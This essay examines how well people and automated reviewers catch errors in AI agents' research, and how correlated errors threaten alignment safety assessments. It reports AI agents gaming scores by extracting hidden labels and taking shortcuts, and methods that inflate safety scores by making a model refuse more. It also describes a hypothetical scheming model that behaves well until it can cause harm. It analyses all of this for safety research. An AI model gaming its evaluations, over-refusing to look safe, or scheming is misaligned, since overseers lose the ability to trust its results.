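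The team also connected the agent to a question-and-answer forum, where it had no template to fill in and no outputs to cite. The correctness of its answers, as graded by a language model, dropped "meaningfully". Daley and colleagues call this the clearest evidence that the enforced rules account for the difference. The drop fits that explanation, but they give no figures, and forum questions may be harder than requests for a standard report. A controlled comparison found that the template made repeated reports more similar, which is useful but doesn't make them correct. A fair test would be to ask the agent the same questions with and without the template.

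Links don't help with every kind of error. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), the researchers planted two kinds in a chatbot's claims about a dataset. In the first, the chatbot misread the output of correct code, which a reader can discover by following the link. In the second, the code skipped a filter, for instance by counting all patients instead of those aged 45 to 70, so the claim matched its source but was still wrong. In an earlier experiment, where every claim was true, people tended to rate the claims as more accurate when they came with links. Links may therefore also make people trust false claims that they don't check.

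An analysis can be p-hacked even when every number in the report is correct. In some sessions, Meta's agent recommended techniques such as removing readings from unfavourable days. Some users asked for this kind of help, and their requests sometimes worked. One asked, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" Another had noticed that removing a particular date made the result significant, and asked the agent to find a valid reason for removing it.

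A four-week experiment contains 22 seven-day periods, including four that don't overlap with each other. If the product change does nothing, testing those four alone produces at least one significant result at the 5% level about 19% of the time, and testing the other 18 raises the chance further. The agent does this search in seconds, when it would once have taken an analyst hours.

Daley and colleagues now audit finished sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, and for data removed or experiments extended after someone had seen the results. Users may still search anywhere for a fault, but a decision to launch a product should rest on the metrics and duration fixed before the experiment began. The paper doesn't report how many sessions the audit flags or how many cases it misses. The agent's freedom also has benefits, because the agent once discovered in ten minutes that a metric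 was counting some users' activity twice, an investigation that would otherwise have stayed open for a day.

### Asking for the test that could refute the claim

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two sessions in which the model's mistakes came to light only because the user asked for a check. In the first, the user wanted a tutorial on optimizing programs for a particular chip. Over 38 turns, the user caught four factual errors, including the tutorial's central argument, which didn't apply to the systems actually in use. The user asked for fact-checking twice and still found mistakes afterwards. A requested "triple-check" turned up four more bugs, including an invented function. Later, the model reported that a training run was complete. The user doubted this, and the model corrected itself, having mistaken the target for the progress so far.

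In the second session, the user asked whether Anthropic's API accepts two user messages in a row. The model said yes and gave an elaborate explanation for code that seemed to assume otherwise. It then decided that this explanation was weak and said with equal confidence that the API rejects such messages, relying on documentation it recalled from memory. When the user asked it to test this, the model sent two user messages in a row and the API accepted them, so its first answer had been right, though not its explanation.

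When the model only reconsidered its answer, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The test, a few lines of code, showed which answer was right. A supervisor should ask the agent for an experiment whose result could contradict the claim, not just whether it is sure. These examples, like the case of the 160 extra experiments, were hand-picked, so they don't show how often a user's question uncovers an error.

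The JMIR study has better evidence that asking an agent for checks works. In the original runs, the agent never tested whether the data met the assumptions of its main statistical model, although several variables violated them. When the researchers asked for diagnostic checks, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs. The published human analysis also omitted these checks, so a plan that copies earlier work may omit them too.

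The supervisor has to choose the test with care, because undoing changes one at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. In the spacecraft study, the scaffold tested the agent's nine changes to the target task this way. Five mattered and four seemed to do nothing, but undoing those four together nearly doubled the error, from 0.101 to 0.192 metres.

### How often people catch the errors

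Few controlled studies have measured how often people catch errors in agents' analyses. The closest is the small trial by Queen and colleagues, in which scientists found far more planted errors with an auditing agent than without one. The group without the agent reported 21 problems in an hour, but 20 of these matched none of the planted errors.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, a larger study of programming rather than statistics, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether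 the work is sound.

Programming skill and time spent were better predictors of whether participants fixed the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of this gap is the time it takes to make the fix.

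Participants were more careful after an obvious failure, but not for long. They caught 50% of hidden defects in the task immediately after one. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but the pattern is worrying for anyone supervising an agent that is usually right.

Statistical errors in a research log are probably harder to catch than a defect in one short function, because the log is longer and the code runs without raising an error. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people reading a detailed display of an agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. Even qualified reviewers can't see selection in a finished report, which is partly why statisticians passed 78% of the reports by Miao and colleagues' agents with opposing beliefs.

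People can catch problems that agents miss. In the three experiments described in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), agents tended to find problems by reading code and logs, while the human scientist noticed plots and other outputs that made no physical sense. The scientist also made mistakes, mostly slips such as misreading the status of a run, and the agents corrected some of them. A count of corrected errors leaves out any that neither the scientist nor the agents noticed.

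The JMIR researchers list three steps that an expert should check before anyone reports the results:

- which variables are in the formula
- who is included at the edges of each group
- how the code calculates concordance, a measure of how well the model ranks patients

The third is on the list because one run inflated this measure from 0.75 to 0.87 by splitting the data into too many rows, and nothing in the output looked wrong. The agent needed less supervision when it proposed questions, drafted plans or copied numbers from its logs into the text. Of 17 written summaries, eight were fully satisfactory and two contained serious errors. In one of those two, the agent claimed that patients with better eyesight at the start kept good vision for a shorter time, and explained this as a paradox. An eye specialist would have questioned that claim. The study covers one dataset and one model, and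 the researchers found the errors by comparing each run with a known answer, which a real supervisor doesn't have.

Ding and colleagues point out that if a reviewer records only "accept" or "reject", nobody can later tell whether an approval was careful or automatic. A laboratory could test its reviewers by planting a few known errors in the work they check and counting how many they catch. This might also keep reviewers alert, since attention faded quickly in the programming study, but nobody has tested that on research logs.

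### Dividing the expert's time

Suppose an agent's reports contain 200 claims and 30 of them are wrong. An automated reviewer catches 90% of the wrong claims and raises a false alarm on 10% of the correct ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Correct | 17 | 153 | 170 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

An expert who checks the 44 flagged claims can find 27 of the 30 errors. If the expert also checks 20 of the other 156 claims, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the three remaining errors is 1 − (136 × 135 × 134) / (156 × 155 × 154), or about 34%. The expert would find about 27 errors on average with these 64 checks, compared with about ten if all 64 were chosen at random without the automated reviewer.

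The random sample is a poor way to find the last three errors, since the expert would have to check 84 of the 156 claims to have a 90% chance of finding at least one. A clean sample isn't very reassuring either, because finding no errors in 20 claims is compatible with as many as 24 among the 156. But the random sample is the only one of these checks that can reveal that the automated reviewer is much worse than people think, and results from many projects can be pooled. The expert should also check every claim that the main conclusion depends on, whether or not the reviewer flagged it.

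This calculation assumes the expert recognises every error on sight. At the 39% rate from the programming study, the expert would find only about 11 of the 27 flagged errors. The true figure is probably higher, since the expert would know from the flags where to look.

The 90% is an assumption too. Automated reviewers have scored from about 30% to 99% on planted errors, depending on the model and the test. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best single system caught 71. At that rate, a reviewer would miss about nine of the 30 wrong claims. All the systems together caught 93, so running several different reviewers helps. However, Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also increase with more reviewers.

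The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Checking a random sample of claims won't reveal an omission, because an omission leaves no claim to check. The expert can look for omissions by going through the approved plan and the automatic log and checking whether each promised run, baseline and test appears in the report.

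## Shared errors in automated alignment research

The checks described so far apply to one project at a time. A laboratory deciding whether to release a model has to combine many projects, and an error that they share can survive even if each report looks sound. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, examine a plan in which each generation of agents researches the safety of the next. The work ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. Their argument has four premises:

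1. The assessment rests on indirect measures of alignment, such as honesty benchmarks.
2. Deciding what those measures imply is hard to supervise, because people's own judgement of the answer is systematically flawed.
3. The errors in agents' studies are correlated, probably more than those in studies by different people.
4. A wrong assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake.

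These premises support their warning that even agents with no hidden aims could produce a badly wrong assessment, though the paper doesn't estimate how likely that is.

Human research contains such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the others. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as saving a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py` when the tested model might see the file name.

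### Two experiments with a trusted score

Agents have already done well at alignment research when people gave them a score to improve. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels, with the weak model standing in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

(new method − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

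If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, correct labels would give 80%, and a new method gives 75%, the method recovers 0.75 of the gap. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days on four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap, which served as the human baseline. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, with 800 hours of combined work and at a cost of about $18,000.

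To guard against overfitting, Wen and colleagues removed the labels from the agents' workspaces, scored predictions on a separate server, and tested two finished methods on mathematics and coding data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where the human baseline recovered about half as much. The second method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance in coding.

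These guards did not stop the agents from finding shortcuts. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the weak model. Others recovered hidden labels by submitting both possible answers to a question and seeing which one raised the score. The team disqualified the entries it caught but had predicted none of these tricks. Some shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on test questions from a different source or difficulty level, so an ordinary held-out test would not have exposed them.

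The method that brought no significant gain on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, was probably not the agents' best. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap on chat data. The method that recovered 0.97 has therefore apparently not been tested on that model.

The second experiment covers ten known alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks and *sycophancy* (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). A later version appears in Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to retrain a small open model. A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of three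 to five such scores, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 40%, 40% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks therefore scores 0, although its ordinary average is 27%.

The agents submitted trained models instead of answers and never saw the test questions. They had to describe each method before seeing its result, and a monitor compared the description with the code. The operating system blocked their access to a hidden benchmark, on which the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In almost every comparison, they reduced bad behaviour in Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke another and a judge model rates the replies.

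For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and conclude only that agents can supply promising methods in bulk. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

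In an early test on a larger scale, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Some of the 65% may be luck, because the best version was chosen using the same kind of audit. The audit also covered only the ten failures that the researchers had listed.

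### What the score leaves out

In the first version of their study, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version refers to evaluations specified in advance, which is more accurate because people still had to choose the benchmarks.

One team of agents used a single benchmark to develop defenses against *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in its data. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second, and it widened the gap by 12% on a third. Three more teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark and improved their score on it, but their best methods produced almost no average change on benchmarks they hadn't worked on.

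Some methods raised the score by making the model refuse more. On one jailbreak benchmark, the methods that failed a check for excessive refusals had closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed. Without that check, an agent could have reported a large, repeatable gain in safety from a model that had mostly stopped being useful. The researchers included the check because they already knew that refusing is the easiest way to look safe, but somebody would have to think of a check for an unfamiliar failure.

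A higher score on several benchmarks doesn't guarantee safer behaviour either. For deception, Petri rated the untrained model 7.5 on a scale where lower is safer. A mid-ranked method on the leaderboard lowered this to 5.4, and the winner lowered it to 5.7. That difference is within the noise, and the winner did slightly better than the mid-ranked method on prompt injection. With four methods audited for each of two failures, the data can't show whether the benefit levels off or just grows slowly.

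The check on general ability has a statistical weakness that agents' own experiments often share. It rejects a method only if the trained model's confidence interval on a test lies entirely below the untrained model's, so it misses drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and every method passed. If training had no effect on these scores, ten independent runs would all show a drop about once in 1,000 times. Some of the runs share a starting model, which makes this result more likely to occur by chance, but the drop is probably real. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

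A separate evaluator with a trusted score removes some of the errors described in earlier sections and leaves others:

| Error | Does a trusted score remove it? |
|---|---|
| Invented or misplaced scores | Yes, if the evaluator reports them directly |
| Inflation from choosing the best of many runs | Yes, if the final test played no part in the choice |
| Changing the metric after seeing results | Yes, for the main claim |
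| Noise between runs | No, but repeated runs can measure and reduce it |
| Data leakage and shortcuts | Only if the final test doesn't share them |
| Confounders | No, if the claim is about why one model scored higher |
| A wrong explanation of the gain | No |
| A score that doesn't track alignment | No |

Suppose the laboratory asks an agent to raise the honesty score from 61. If the agent reports 67, the laboratory can check that score with a fresh test. Now suppose the laboratory asks whether a model that scores 67 is less likely to deceive its developers than one that scores 61. Using more seeds and test questions will make the scores more precise, but it won't settle this. The agent has to judge how well the benchmark represents situations that nobody can safely test, and the person checking its judgement has no known correct answer to compare it with.

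Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that much empirical alignment research resembles ordinary science, and that companies that want to automate other research also need to solve the problem of evaluating it. These points are somewhat reassuring because they reduce the number of judgements that are hard to supervise, but a safety assessment still needs some of those judgements. The essay adds that the companies' solutions might come too late, and that some alignment work may be especially hard to evaluate.

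Bowkis and colleagues support their premise mainly with examples, such as the nineteenth-century belief in the *aether*, a substance that supposedly carried light waves. They don't measure how often people misjudge alignment evidence, but they suggest two ways to find out. Non-experts could supervise agents on tasks that experts can grade, or agents could repeat finished research projects that they haven't seen.

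### What twenty studies are worth

Combining studies is simple if their errors are independent. If each study's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation r, the average of n studies has variance s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. Independent studies would give s²/n. The *effective number* of studies is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the errors of 20 studies have a pairwise correlation r of 0.3, the effective number of independent studies is 20/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 3. Adding more studies hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 3.3 here.

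| Correlation between errors | 5 studies | 20 studies | 100 studies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Suppose 20 studies of the honesty term find an average gain of 1.0 point, and each has a standard error of 2 points. If their errors are independent, the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.1 to 1.9. With a correlation of 0.3, it runs from −1.3 to 3.3.

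Running more seeds in each study would not solve this. In the example, 30% of the variance is common to all the studies, perhaps because they use the same flawed benchmark. Quadrupling the seeds in every study reduces only the other 70%, so the standard error of the average falls only from 1.16 points to 1.11.

A shared assumption can have an even larger effect on a safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the laboratory starts with a 20% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the laboratory treats the papers as independent, they lower the chance to about 0.02%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the results would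 be equally likely whether or not the model is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher, and a thousand more papers based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

### Why agents' errors might coincide

If one model runs, analyses and reviews all the studies, it can make the same mistake at each stage. It may choose the same unsuitable metric in every project, interpret every ambiguous result the same way, and accept both choices as a reviewer. Agents that share code can also copy each other's bugs. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, and ran and judged the audits. The public benchmarks gave some protection against shared errors, since most of them came from other research groups.

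Using models from different companies may not do much to reduce shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families.

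Kohli estimates that a similar panel of people is worth four to six independent votes. That comparison favours people, because the right answer was whichever one most human annotators chose. But the nine models were still worth only two independent votes on a different task with fixed answers.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. But two forecasters who correctly give an event a 70% chance will have the same error whether or not it happens, so some of this correlation reflects good forecasts of uncertain events.

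Language models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Better models make fewer mistakes, though, so the number of shared mistakes could still fall.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why the accuracy of each model can matter more than diversity among models. They used the internal activity of 15 open models to read each model's verdicts on true and false statements. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. If two models each accept 20% of false statements with a correlation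 of 0.36, they both accept about 10%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8%, while halving each model's error rate instead reduces it to 4%.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. They present a statement and its opposite separately to two models, and if both models accept both statements, the models must share an error. A laboratory could try this with conclusions from an experiment log. The check would miss any case where both models accept the same wrong conclusion and reject its opposite.

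Alizadeh and colleagues provide the best evidence against a uniform machine approach. Twenty runs of Codex on the immigration question used methods about as varied as those of 20 human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models. On most individual outcomes, the agents' estimates resembled the human teams' estimates. But on an index combining several outcomes, both agents' estimates differed from the human ones in the same direction, possibly because both agents tended to build the index the same way.

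Agents that compete for a score seem to converge more. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In a test on jailbreaks, giving five agents different human ideas made their early methods more varied, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, agents that started in different directions stayed more diverse and scored higher. Varied methods can still share errors, because different ways of raising a flawed honesty score all inherit its flaw.

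Nobody has measured the correlation between errors in agents' alignment studies, so the 0.3 in the example is an assumption. Kohli's 0.39 comes from judging sentences, a task that leaves much less room for different approaches than a research project does. Bowkis and colleagues add that papers in a group can depend on each other even when no two are correlated, which the formula for the effective number would not account for.

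### Finding the mistake in time

Science usually recovers from shared errors because later experiments expose them, as happened with the aether. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, expects something similar in alignment. Leike argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that developers can improve their safeguards gradually as models improve. Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* lists worrying behaviour in earlier models, such as Claude 3.7's habit of cheating on software tests, but concludes that the problem increasingly looks solvable.

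This is a good answer for failures that people can see and survive. If a new model gives in to users too easily, someone will notice, and the developer can correct both the model and the benchmark that missed the problem. But a scheming model might behave well until it had an opportunity to do serious harm, so developers could learn little from its early record.

Under the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, a model that passes its assessment helps to assess its successor. If the first assessment is wrong, a misaligned model could help produce the evidence that its successor is safe.
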